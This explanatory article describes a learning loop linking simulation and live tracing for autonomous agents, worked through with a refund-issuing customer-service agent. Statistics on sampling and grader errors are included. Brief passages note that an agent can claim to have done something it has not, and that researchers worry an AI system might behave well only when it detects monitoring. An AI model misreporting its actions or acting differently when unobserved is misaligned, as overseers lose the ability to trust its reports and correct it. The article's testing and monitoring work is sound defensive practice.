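# Simulation and observability as a learning loop for autonomous systems

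## What are simulation and observability, and why connect them?

Developers use simulation mainly before release, and observability after it, to find out how an autonomous system behaves. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions over several steps without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars and AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) to work through a task by operating other software. In simulation, developers run the system against an artificial version of its users, tools or surroundings, so its actions have no real effects. Observability means recording enough about the system's live behaviour to work out what it did and why, including when it fails in ways nobody expected.

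Developers often treat simulation and observability as separate activities. They inspect recordings of an agent's runs when something breaks, but, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), they rarely turn those checks into automated tests. A learning loop connects the two. Developers use what they find in live use to change their tests, their safeguards or the system itself, then simulate, release and observe the changed version. Waymo and other operators of driverless cars run such loops.

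### A customer-service agent that can issue refunds

An online shop might use a customer-service agent that can look up orders, read the refund policy and issue refunds. This agent fits the description in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, because it combines at least one generative AI model with software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The agent can correct a wrong answer in its next message, but the shop may never recover a refund paid to the wrong person.

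To simulate this agent, developers have a second language model play the customer. They also replace the real order database with invented orders and use a dummy payment service that accepts refund requests without moving any money. Each run begins from a scenario, which defines the starting situation and the events that may follow, such as an annoyed customer with a cracked kettle ordered eleven days ago. A pass condition determines whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example for a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. Afterwards, the records must list the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed, because an agent can say it has done something when it hasn't. A single pass is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Anthropic calculates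 that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed in three consecutive runs only about 42% of the time.

The shop can also put guardrails around the agent, which are checks or limits outside the main decision-maker that block, change or escalate an action. For example, the payment service might reject any refund larger than the order, or hold any refund above 100 dollars until an employee approves it. These checks still work when the model misreads the policy, provided they do not rely on the model's reading. NIST lists tool restrictions and human approval of consequential actions among the controls that operators might use.

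### Log replay and closed-loop simulation

The easiest way to get realistic test inputs is to reuse recorded ones. In log replay, developers feed a system inputs recorded during live use and observe what it does. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version for chat models, in which developers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply, and have an unreleased model write a new one. The inputs are real, but the replay ends with that reply. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle, and the new agent requests a photograph where the old one paid at once. The recording doesn't contain a photograph or show how the customer would have reacted to the request.

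In closed-loop simulation, the surroundings respond to what the system does, and each response becomes the system's next input. Driving researchers have distinguished this from open-loop simulation for years. *nuPlan*, a benchmark for the software that plans a car's path, offers both modes, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains. Its open-loop mode plays back a recorded drive whatever the planner proposes, while its closed-loop mode moves the car as the planner directs. Recorded traffic matches the original drive almost perfectly as long as the car does what the original driver did. If the planner brakes earlier, the recorded car behind keeps coming at its recorded speed, and the simulation soon shows something that could not have happened on the road. nuPlan therefore also provides vehicles that react to the car and to one another, although its pedestrians and cyclists still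 follow the recording.

Some simulations respond only partly to the car's actions. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates new camera views as the car moves but keeps the other traffic on its recorded paths. That traffic moves realistically and repeatably, but it never reacts to the car. Models that control reactive traffic, however, can behave unrealistically. *RECAST* (2026) tested one unchanged image-based planner in closed-loop runs with several methods of rendering the surrounding vehicles, and the outcomes differed. A crash in simulation may therefore be caused by the simulator rather than the planner.

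Testing agents that use tools poses a problem that testing chat models doesn't. An unreleased agent acting on live systems during a test could cause the damage developers are trying to forecast, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's method. This is why the test uses the dummy payment service, which has to respond as the real one would.

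### Observability and monitoring

Rudolf Kálmán coined "observability" in 1960 for control theory, where it measures how well one can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. Software engineers borrowed the word, and O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* contrasts it with monitoring. Engineers who monitor a system predict how it might fail, choose measures such as the error rate, set thresholds and wait for an alarm. Observability is for failures they did not predict. The writers acknowledge that they sell observability tools, so their low opinion of monitoring should carry somewhat less weight. The distinction still holds, because a threshold can only catch problems that show up in what engineers thought to measure.

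Suppose the shop monitors response times, failed payments and refunds per hour, and the agent refunds the wrong one of a customer's two orders. The refund goes through, the reply is quick and the hourly total looks normal. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two similar examples. A medical scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, then finds no free slot. An expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. In both cases, every tool call can return success.

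Developers need a trace, the ordered record of one run, including inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and the versions in use. For ordinary software, the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for recording software behaviour, defines a trace as the path of a single request through a set of services. An agent's trace needs more than that path. In the expenses example, a conventional trace would list receipt parsing, classification, policy check and payment, each complete and in the right order, but it would not show why the agent counted a tour as a conference. Huo and colleagues therefore want each step to include the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the result. The version numbers let developers check whether a failure began with a new model or a reworded policy.

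With such traces, the shop can answer questions that nobody planned for, such as how many of last month's conversations involved a customer with two open orders, and which order the agent refunded. Anthropic used tracing in a similar way to diagnose failures in Claude Research, a system whose agents search for information in parallel. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), users complained that the system missed information that was easy to find, and the team could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, bad choices of source or broken tools. After adding tracing to the live system, the team located the failures and addressed their causes.

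### What each one lacks

Simulation covers only what its builders represented. If every simulated customer has a single order, even a million runs won't reveal that the system confuses two orders. OpenAI makes a similar point about hand-built tests, which can measure a new kind of misbehaviour only if developers already know which harm to look for. Passing such tests can also give developers false confidence if the tests don't resemble real use.

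Live observation shows what customers actually do, but it finds a failure only after it has happened. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of that delay by running 32 small tasks, including refund-like order processing, three times each, with a deliberate error planted in 72 of the 96 runs. Some wrong actions left permanent records. When repair began only after a run had failed, 99% of runs ended in the correct final state, but only 50% avoided an unsafe operation, the same share as with no repair at all. Interrupting runs when a fault appeared raised that share to 87.5%. The remaining failures involved actions that were already irreversible by the next check. The detector caught all 72 faults, but the experimenters had designed them, and live faults will be harder to catch.

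A live record also cannot show what another action would have done. The trace shows that the agent paid at once and the customer left satisfied, but not whether the same customer would have accepted a voucher. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, gives part of the answer by comparing averages. But it is slow, covers only versions the shop is willing to release, and cannot show what would have happened in an individual conversation. Closed-loop simulation can try the voucher a hundred times on a model of the same customer, though the model may respond differently from the real person.

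### Why a system's own actions change what it meets

A wrong step by the refund agent changes the next message it receives, whereas a wrong weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If the agent asks a curt question, the customer may get angry, and the agent's training data and tests may contain few angry customers. Records of human staff are an incomplete guide because competent staff seldom faced the situations that the agent's mistakes will create. Records of the agent's predecessor are incomplete too, because its mistakes led to different situations.

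*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gave an early formal statement of the problem. It studied programs that learn to copy an expert from demonstrations. Suppose such a program chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, the first mistake can come at any step, with probability ε each time, and can lead to up to T mistakes in total. The worst case is therefore T²ε mistakes, compared with about Tε if one mistake didn't lead to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell credit this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. With an error rate of 1% and a 20-step task, that is up to 4 mistakes instead of 0.2.

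Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts by training a program on the expert's demonstrations. The program then acts for itself, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the program trains again on the old and new examples together. In a racing game, extra laps of human driving did not help the baseline program stay on the track, because the laps were much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. After 15 rounds of training, the DAgger program never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program that had learned only from the expert's demonstrations kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free.

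DAgger guarantees a bound that grows with uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the program itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty for the rest of the task if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, but if even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T and DAgger loses its advantage over plain copying. Sending money to a stranger's account is a nearly unrecoverable mistake, which is a good reason to look for such mistakes in simulation first.

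The problem also affects language models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that agents diverged further from experts as a run went on, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates the original argument for these systems. How much the problem matters depends on how far the system can depart from the recorded data. When OpenAI replaced one reply in each recorded conversation, Williams and colleagues traced the largest forecasting errors mostly to differences between the test and live environments, and less to the age of the conversations.

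The advice to collect examples from the situations the current version reaches applies to a learning loop, but the theorem itself does not. The theorem assumes that an expert labels every situation the program reaches, and a team will review only some of its traces.

### The loop in order

For the refund agent, one turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. Developers simulate the new version. If it meets the pass conditions, they hand on a candidate for release, together with a list of the situations they have not tried.
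2. They release it to a few users, perhaps one conversation in a hundred, which limits how many people a fault can reach. Anthropic moved users of Claude Research gradually from old versions to new ones, in that case to protect tasks already under way. This step yields real conversations.
3. The shop records those conversations as traces and keeps the payment records beside them, so that reviewers can compare what the agent announced with what it did.
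4. Graders, who may be people, programs or other models, label traces as acceptable or faulty. Customers' complaints add cases that the graders missed. The faulty traces go forward.
5. Developers look for the earliest step that went wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a payment service rejects a refund because the request lacks a "refund reason code". The fault lies one step earlier, where the agent that checked the policy had labelled the same field "reason". The result is a cause, and a description of the situation that brought it out.
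6. They change the system, the tests or the guardrails, or some combination.
7. They simulate again, with the old scenarios and the new one. The new scenario stays in the collection as a regression test, a check that a fixed failure has not returned.

Every step of the loop after release depends on recording what the system does. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, argues that without structured records, a system cannot feed outcomes back to the parts that produced them.

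### Changing the system, the tests or the guardrails

Suppose the live finding is that the agent confuses two orders from the same customer. Developers can change the system by instructing the agent to ask which order the customer means. They can change the tests by adding simulated customers with two orders, which protects no one today but will show whether the new instruction works. Or they can change a guardrail so that the payment service refuses any refund without an order number that the customer has confirmed. The guardrail can help before the agent has improved, but it doesn't make the agent any better at telling orders apart. The shop probably wants all three changes for this failure.

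In other cases only the test is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the program around the model was made less restrictive. Retraining the model because of the first score would have addressed the wrong problem.

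A new test can also push the system too far. If the shop adds only scenarios where the agent should refuse a refund, the agent may end up refusing nearly everyone. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search, and its team wrote tests for both questions that need a search and questions that don't.

Guardrails also need to be simulated, because they change the situations the agent faces next. Once the shop holds refunds above 100 dollars for approval, the agent will face customers who are waiting, some who ask again, and perhaps a few who split one claim into two. The reasoning of Ross and colleagues implies that traces from before the rule will contain few conversations like these.

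## How are failures found in live behaviour?

The learning loop can fix only the failures that somebody finds, and a refund agent's failures are hard to find. The agent might hold 100,000 conversations in a month, far more than the shop's staff can read. Many of the faulty ones will look like successes, as the refund for the wrong order did. Huo and colleagues point out that the effects of an early bad decision may show only many steps later. The shop therefore needs traces detailed enough to explain a failure, and a sensible way to choose which ones to read.

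### What a trace must hold

Suppose a reviewer finds a conversation in which the agent refunded the wrong one of a customer's two orders. Developers feed the same messages to the same agent, and this time it refunds the right one. This may be because the database now lists the wrong order as already refunded, which leaves the agent only one order to choose. If the trace had included the list of orders as the agent first received it, the developers could have rerun the agent with the same data.

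Other gaps cause similar trouble. The table lists what the shop should record and how OpenTelemetry's conventions treated each item before the project moved the conventions to a new location in June 2026. The conventions set common names and rules for the fields in a trace so that different tools can read it. The entries come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A span is the record of one operation within a trace.

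| What to record | What goes wrong without it | OpenTelemetry's conventions before the move |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, customer's messages, agent's replies | Nobody can tell what the customer asked for | Off by default |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The trace shows a refund but not which order | Tool name recommended; arguments and results off by default |
| State before and after the run | A rerun starts from a changed database, and reviewers cannot check what the refund altered | No dedicated field |
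| Guardrail decisions | A blocked refund looks like the agent's own refusal | No dedicated field |
| Model that answered | The provider may have updated the model behind an unchanged name | Recommended |
| Agent version | Developers may debug a release that never had the fault | Required when available |
| Prompt version | Developers may test a policy wording that the agent never received | No dedicated field |
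| Tool definitions and versions | A renamed parameter looks like the agent's mistake | Definitions off by default; no dedicated field for versions |
| Random seed and sampling settings | A rerun is more likely to take a different path | Seed required if the request includes one; temperature recommended |

Developers can add custom fields for the missing items, but other tools won't be able to interpret them. The conventions have separate fields for the model the developer requested and the model that replied, with examples such as the general name "gpt-4" for the first and the dated version "gpt-4-0613" for the second. A trace with only the general name may not identify which version failed.

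Even with a complete trace, developers may not be able to reproduce a failure, because language models choose their words partly at random. Reusing the seed, the number that starts the random process, makes the same result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Huo and colleagues say that developers must control, replay or at least log these random elements to reproduce a failure, and that current testing frameworks give them little help. If the agent picks the wrong order in one of every 20 runs on average from the same starting point, there is about a 60% chance that the fault won't appear in ten reruns. Developers would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

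Full traces are also long. Huo and colleagues report that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. When several agents on separate machines share a task, their records may not combine into a consistent whole. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects such problems for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. According to one of those papers, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent at the same moment.

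### Why the default settings record so little

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that traces hold only metadata by default, such as model names, token counts and durations, because prompts and tool arguments can contain sensitive data. Developers can opt in to recording the content of conversations. Without that content, the shop would know that its agent called the refund tool and how long the call took, but not which order the agent refunded. The caution is reasonable, but it means the shop has to choose what to keep before it knows what will go wrong.

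OpenTelemetry gives developers two alternatives to recording no content. They can put the content in the trace, which suits testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. The version from before the move did not define a common way to record those references and had only a "TODO" in its place.

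The conventions remain unfinished. Boyu Wang reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that the conventions' new repository had no official release and was still labelled "Development" as of 21 August 2026. The newer conventions do include a standard way to attach a grader's score and explanation, which should make it easier to keep both with the trace they concern.

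On 8 October, security specialist Fngi (2026) still described the conventions as unstable in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, and warned that a renamed field can make a dashboard miss some data without showing an error. If the shop counts faults by filtering on the old name, the count will fall after a software update and look like an improvement. Fngi advises teams to convert field names to one consistent set and regularly check what share of the data their dashboards cover.

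Somebody also has to add the recording to each framework for building agents. That takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plans and the code.

### Ways of finding failures

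Fixed alerts are the cheapest method and can cover every trace, but like all monitoring, they catch only what somebody thought to measure. At best, an unexplained jump in a metric such as refunds per hour suggests a new problem, which people must then identify. Participants in the NIST workshops also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be.

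User complaints can reveal a failure that nobody had named, because customers describe problems without knowing the shop's categories. Complaints first revealed that Claude Research was missing information, although the team needed traces to find the cause. But customers complain about failures that hurt them, so someone who is refunded twice the right amount may not report it. One participant in Rao and colleagues' study said that people ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. Others never report a problem because it takes too much effort or they don't know that they can.

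A model grader can read all 100,000 conversations. If developers give it a checklist of known faults, it will mostly find those faults. It may find something new if they also ask an open question, such as whether anything in the conversation would surprise the shop's manager. The grader can only judge what the trace contains, and if it misreads the refund policy in the same way as the agent, it will approve the agent's mistakes. Developers need correct answers to check the grader against, but in the literature that Rao and colleagues review, such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. For the shop, the correct answer may arrive weeks later, when a customer disputes a payment with the bank.

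Clustering groups similar traces so that people can look at the groups before individual traces. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, was an early clustering system for conversations with a language model. A model summarised the conversations, software grouped the summaries, and analysts studied descriptions of the groups without reading the conversations. At the shop, an unexpected group of customer requests to reverse a refund could expose the two-order mistake before anyone thought to look for it. Clustering works less well for a failure that has happened only twice or is grouped with many ordinary conversations on the same subject. Clio's developers acknowledged that it could not definitively determine what users intended and that its findings might not apply to other AI systems.

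In random review, people read a random sample of traces. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a particular fault, so every failure that a reader could recognise in a trace has a known chance of appearing in the sample. That chance is small for rare failures. If a fault affects 10 conversations in 100,000, a 1% random sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Reports from outsiders can reveal failures that the system's own records don't show. For example, cameras on school buses recorded driverless cars passing the buses illegally. Banks, journalists and researchers can also see consequences that never reach the developer. But such reports arrive haphazardly. Participants told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, that companies have little incentive to report their own incidents, and that it is unclear where to report odd model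 behaviour that isn't an ordinary security flaw. Public AI incident databases also use different criteria, so their totals are hard to compare.

Some researchers cited by Rao and colleagues warn that an AI system might behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it thinks detection is unlikely. This is a worry for every method that relies on traces. Outside evidence, such as a bank's record of where money went, is harder for the system to influence than traces are.

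### Estimating how many failures there are

The methods tend to catch different failures, so the number of faults that reviewers confirm is a poor guide to the number that occurred. Suppose alerts, complaints and a model grader together flag 2,000 of the month's 100,000 traces. Reviewers read all 2,000 and find 300 faulty. They also read 980 random traces from the other 98,000 and find 2 faulty.

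Dividing the 302 confirmed faults by all 100,000 traces gives a failure rate of 0.3%, which is probably too low because it leaves out any faults in the 97,020 unread traces. Dividing by the 2,980 traces that reviewers read gives about 10%, which is far too high, since the shop picked two thirds of those traces because they looked bad.

Weighting corrects for the way the shop chose the traces. Each randomly chosen trace stands for 100 of the 98,000, since reviewers read one in every 100. Each suspicious trace stands only for itself, since reviewers read them all. The estimate is therefore:

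(300 × 1) + (2 × 100) = 500 faults, or 0.5% of all traces.

This figure is the best of the three, but 200 of the 500 faults are extrapolated from only two traces. A 95% confidence interval for the unsuspicious traces runs from roughly 25 to 720 faults, which puts the total between about 325 and 1,020. The shop can be fairly confident that its confirmed count is too low, but it cannot tell by how much.

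More random review would narrow the range. Suppose reviewers read only 1,000 of the suspicious traces, also chosen at random, and used the time saved to read 1,000 more of the others. The standard error of the total, which measures how far the estimate is typically off by chance, would fall from about 140 faults to about 100. But the shop would miss about 150 real failures that it could have confirmed and fixed. I expect most teams to keep reading the suspicious traces and to treat the random sample as separate work needed to estimate the failure rate.

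The weights must also account for traces that the shop never kept, because many recording systems save storage by keeping only a fraction of runs. If the shop keeps one ordinary trace in ten and reviewers read one in 100 of those, each trace they read stands for 1,000 conversations. A system that decides whether to keep a trace at the start of a run cannot favour the runs that later fail. OpenTelemetry allows for this early decision by listing a few fields, such as the model's name, that software should supply at the start of an operation because they can affect whether its record is kept. To favour failed runs, the shop needs either to keep everything for a while or to decide after each run has ended.

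### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

The calculation above assumes that people judged every reviewed trace correctly. If the shop relies on a model grader alone, it has to allow for the grader's errors, as described by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of faulty traces that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound traces that it does not flag.

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.2% of all traces. If p is the true failure rate, the flags come from 90% of the faulty traces and 1% of the sound ones:

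0.012 = 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p)

Solving for p gives 0.002 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.22%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Out of 100,000 traces, about 225 are faulty, and the grader catches about 202 of them. It also flags about 998 sound traces, so roughly five in six flags are false alarms. These waste reviewers' time, and they would do more harm to customers if the shop used the same grader as a guardrail to block refunds.

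The correction depends heavily on the specificity, because sound traces far outnumber faulty ones. If the true specificity were 98.8%, false alarms would account for the entire 1.2%, and the estimated failure rate would be zero. At 99.2%, the estimate would double to about 0.45%. Sensitivity matters much less here, because lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 0.22% to 0.25%.

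Few teams will know their grader's specificity that precisely. If people label 1,000 sound traces and the grader wrongly flags 10, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9%. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 labelled traces. Specificity may also change when the agent, the grader or the mix of customers changes.

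For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check the flagged traces and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results as before. This method doesn't require knowing the grader's error rates. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the people judge correctly.

### Records that are missing

A random sample represents only the conversations the shop recorded and still has. Some customers refuse recording, some later ask the shop to delete their data, and the shop may erase everything after a fixed period. Even with names removed, timestamps and details of what an agent did can still help someone identify the user, as Rao and colleagues note. They also cite research on chatbot conversations in which automatic detectors of personal data mostly missed the sensitive information in sexually explicit stories. Outside reviewers face further barriers,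 because the law and a company's contracts with business customers may forbid it to share personal data without consent.

Missing records bias the estimated failure rate if the customers they belong to have different experiences from the rest. Suppose 20% of customers opt out of recording. The shop measures a failure rate of 0.5% among the others, but the rate among those who opted out is 1.5%, perhaps because they more often have complicated orders. The overall rate is then 0.7%, and reading more of the recorded traces won't reveal the difference. Deletion can cause similar problems. Customers whom the agent treated badly may be more likely to ask for their records to be deleted. And if the shop erases traces after 30 days, it will have nothing to examine when a bank disputes a refund on day 45.

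Some use of the system may never reach the logs. Participants in the NIST workshops said that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer provides approved tools. An employer that studies only the approved tools could miss the tasks for which employees found them inadequate.

The shop has several partial remedies. It can review a random sample of conversations before their deletion date. Where the law and its promises to customers allow, it can keep the verdict and a few non-identifying fields after erasing the text. It can also ask a customer who complains for permission to examine the conversation, which helps explain that failure but gives little evidence of how common it is.

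To measure the bias, the shop must keep payment records for all customers, so it can compare how often it has to correct refunds for those who allow recording and those who don't. If the rates differ, it can weight the recorded conversations so that their refund sizes and numbers of open orders match those of all customers. This works only if recorded and unrecorded customers with similar orders have similar failure rates, which the shop cannot check from the traces. Without the refund comparison, it should describe the 0.5% as the failure rate among recorded conversations only.

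## How does a live failure become a simulated test?

A customer returns a kettle that cost 40 dollars, and the refund agent asks the payment service to send the money back. The service sends it, but its reply doesn't arrive within the refund tool's ten-second limit, so the tool reports a timeout. The agent tries again and gets a confirmation. It tells the customer that 40 dollars are on the way, but the customer receives both refunds, a total of 80 dollars.

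Developers need a test to find out whether adding "never refund twice" to the agent's instructions fixes the fault. The test must fail for the same reason as the live run and pass only when the fault is gone.

### Finding the first wrong decision

Developers first copy the trace and the payment records, before any deletion date, along with the versions of the model, prompt and tools. They need both records because the trace shows one timeout and one success, while the payment records show two transfers. All later experiments should use copies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording each changed step as a new branch instead of overwriting the original event, which remains evidence.

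The timeout is the first failure in the trace, but the agent didn't cause it. The agent's first wrong decision was to send a second request without checking whether the first had gone through. Developers should confirm that the model made this decision, because payment software often resends a request automatically after a timeout. In that case, the trace would show two requests with no model step between them.

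*VERSE* (2026) found that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it began, so finding the step may require rerunning the agent. In one experiment, it cut failed coding runs down to smaller sets of steps and accepted a set only if its replay failed the same tests as the full run. Of the 235 accepted sets, 230 still contained at least one of the agent's own edits. The other five reproduced the failure without any edit by the agent.

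Developers can check the refund in a similar way by rerunning the conversation without the second request. If the customer still receives 80 dollars, the developers have blamed the wrong step.

### Rebuilding the state and reproducing the failure

To restart the agent just before its mistake, developers restore the instructions, conversation, order record and timeout message it had. They must also restore the payment service's record of the 40 dollars it had already sent, which the agent couldn't see. If the dummy payment service starts with an empty ledger, the agent's second request will make the only payment, and the test won't reproduce the failure.

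Running the whole conversation again rarely works, because the model's choices and the data its tools read may both change. *Chronicle* (2026) proposes cut-point replay, in which developers choose which parts to run again and use recorded answers for the rest. For the refund, the agent's response to the timeout would run again, while the order details would come from the recording. The test also counts the calls to each recorded part, so it can detect when a new version makes more or fewer calls.

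*Chronicle* tried this on six recorded failures. The cut-point tests flagged every faulty version and accepted the fixes and harmless edits. They also caught deliberately broken fixes that a test with recorded answers at every boundary missed. Six failures is a small sample, but the last result makes sense because a mistake inside a part replaced by recorded answers never runs.

Restoring the starting point exactly doesn't guarantee the same failure. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) replayed 536 failures of multi-agent systems three times each, and all 1,608 attempts preserved the recorded steps exactly. Some still didn't reproduce the original failure, because the newly generated steps or the outside world differed. The study therefore measures the share of attempts that fail again and, as a stricter standard, the share of cases that fail all three times.

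Developers also need to check that they have reproduced the right failure. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes tests from bug reports, compares the report, the test and the result, and keeps the test only if the failure matches the report. For example, a crash in the dummy payment service would not reproduce a double payment.

### Where log replay breaks down

Suppose the new version responds to the timeout by looking up the payment's status, a request that isn't in the recording. If the replay software returns the next recorded answer, the agent will receive confirmation of a second refund it never requested. *Repair or Resample?* prevents this by ending the replay when a request is missing, out of order or different from the recorded one. However, the replay then stops just as the new version starts to behave differently, which is the behaviour worth observing.

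Parts of the recording remain useful after the change. If each recorded event lists the inputs it used, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes, software can discard the results that depended on the changed step and keep the rest. For example, it would keep the refund policy that the agent read before that step and discard the customer's thanks for a confirmation that the new version never sent.

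*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways of rerunning a recorded task. Mock replay gives a new model the recorded tool results and compares its conclusions with the old model's. Live replay repeats the original plan on the real systems, so replaying this refund could pay the customer a third time. Mock replay can show whether a new model treats the payment as uncertain after a timeout, but not what happens when the model acts on that conclusion.

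Developers therefore need closed-loop simulation from the first action that differs from the recorded run. The dummy payment service must keep its own ledger so that it can respond correctly to a status request or a repeated refund. Developers must also simulate the customer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* against using a recording of a person's decisions to infer responses that the person never gave.

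### Changing one component at a time

Once the failure recurs often enough to study, developers can restart from the same state with one component changed and everything else fixed. Suppose they run the agent 50 times in each condition and get these results:

| Component changed | Runs with a second refund request | Runs with a double payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Newer language model | 10 | 10 |
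| Timeout message warns that the payment may have gone through | 2 | 2 |
| Payment service recognises repeated requests | 13 | 0 |

The new model makes little difference, while the clearer message prevents most of the repeated requests. In the last condition, the agent still resends, but both requests carry the same identifier, called an idempotency key, so the service pays only once. The shop could sensibly adopt both the clearer message and the key, because the agent would give customers better information and its remaining mistakes would cost less.

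Without this experiment, developers might have replaced the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of coding agents usually blame the model when quality drops after an update to the software around it.

Changing one component at a time can miss failures caused by a combination. For example, the agent may resend only when the timeout message is vague and its instructions also tell it to finish every refund before ending the conversation. Neither condition causes the failure alone, and changing either would stop it, so developers can choose the safer change. Wang, He and colleagues call a rerun with one changed factor a counterfactual fork. They caution that a fork doesn't prove causation by itself, and that developers must still repeat the runs and rule out other differences.

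### Deciding whether the agent or the simulation was wrong

If a failure occurs in live use but never occurred in simulation, the simulation may be faulty. Wang, He and colleagues distinguish three possible conclusions about such a failure, each requiring different work.

The simulation may have correctly represented the constraint that the agent failed under. At the shop, the dummy service would sometimes have paid before timing out, as the real one does, and the agent would have resent the request anyway. Developers should then change the agent's instructions, tools or model, not the simulation.

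Alternatively, the simulation may have left out a real constraint. If the dummy service never paid before timing out, resending was always the right response in simulation, so the tests rewarded the habit that later cost the shop 40 dollars. Developers need to correct the dummy service and then retest every version they might release, because the earlier tests didn't cover this situation. The agent may also need changes.

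Sometimes the evidence is too ambiguous to support either conclusion. The payment provider might list two transfers while the customer's bank shows one, perhaps because the provider cancelled the second transfer or it hasn't arrived yet. Developers should leave the case unresolved until they know what happened to the money. Meanwhile, they can add an identifier to each payment request so that the next dispute is easier to settle.

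Wang, He and colleagues argue that a test system becomes biased toward its own assumptions if it attributes every mismatch to an error by the agent. Their examples, from travel and manufacturing, are invented, and they report no measurements of how reliably reviewers reach the right verdict.

### Writing the pass condition

It is tempting to fail any run in which the agent calls the refund tool twice. That rule would reject an agent that safely resends a request with the same identifier, and accept one that gives up after the timeout even though the customer got nothing. The pass condition should depend on what happened to the money:

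- The ledger shows that the customer received exactly 40 dollars for this order.
- The total never went above 40 dollars during the run.
- The agent's final message agrees with the ledger.

The second requirement catches an agent that pays twice and then recovers the extra money. Checking only the final state would miss this, as it would have missed many of the unsafe operations in the *Agent System Operations* experiment.

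The pass condition needs an exception for runs in which the payment service never recovers. In those runs, the agent should tell the customer that the refund is unconfirmed and hand the open case to an employee. Wang, He and colleagues include a similar case in a small set of machine-readable tests. When an action's effect remains uncertain, the expected status is "unknown" and the task counts as unfulfilled. The agent must not invent a success or blindly resend the request. Their accompanying program checks only the status and doesn't carry out any actions, so it cannot rule out a second payment.

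Because these conditions describe outcomes, a later version of the agent can take different steps and still pass. The conditions also catch faults that don't show in the agent's answer. In the travel example from Wang, He and colleagues, two runs produce the same itinerary at the same price, but in one the agent buys a non-refundable ticket without the required approval.

### From one incident to a family of scenarios

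An agent can pass a test copied exactly from the incident with only a very narrow patch. Suppose the payment service did not respond for 20 seconds in the live incident. A developer changes the agent to wait 30 seconds, look up the payment, and resend the refund if the lookup fails. The agent then passes the copied test every time. But if the service does not respond for two minutes, the lookup also fails, so the agent resends the refund and again pays the customer twice.

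Developers can turn the incident into a family of scenarios by varying the features that might matter:

- The service is silent for 20 seconds, two minutes, an hour or the rest of the run.
- The refund is 5, 40 or 400 dollars, the last of which needs an employee's approval.
- The customer waits quietly, asks whether the money has gone, demands another attempt or claims that it has arrived.
- The first request did or didn't send the money.

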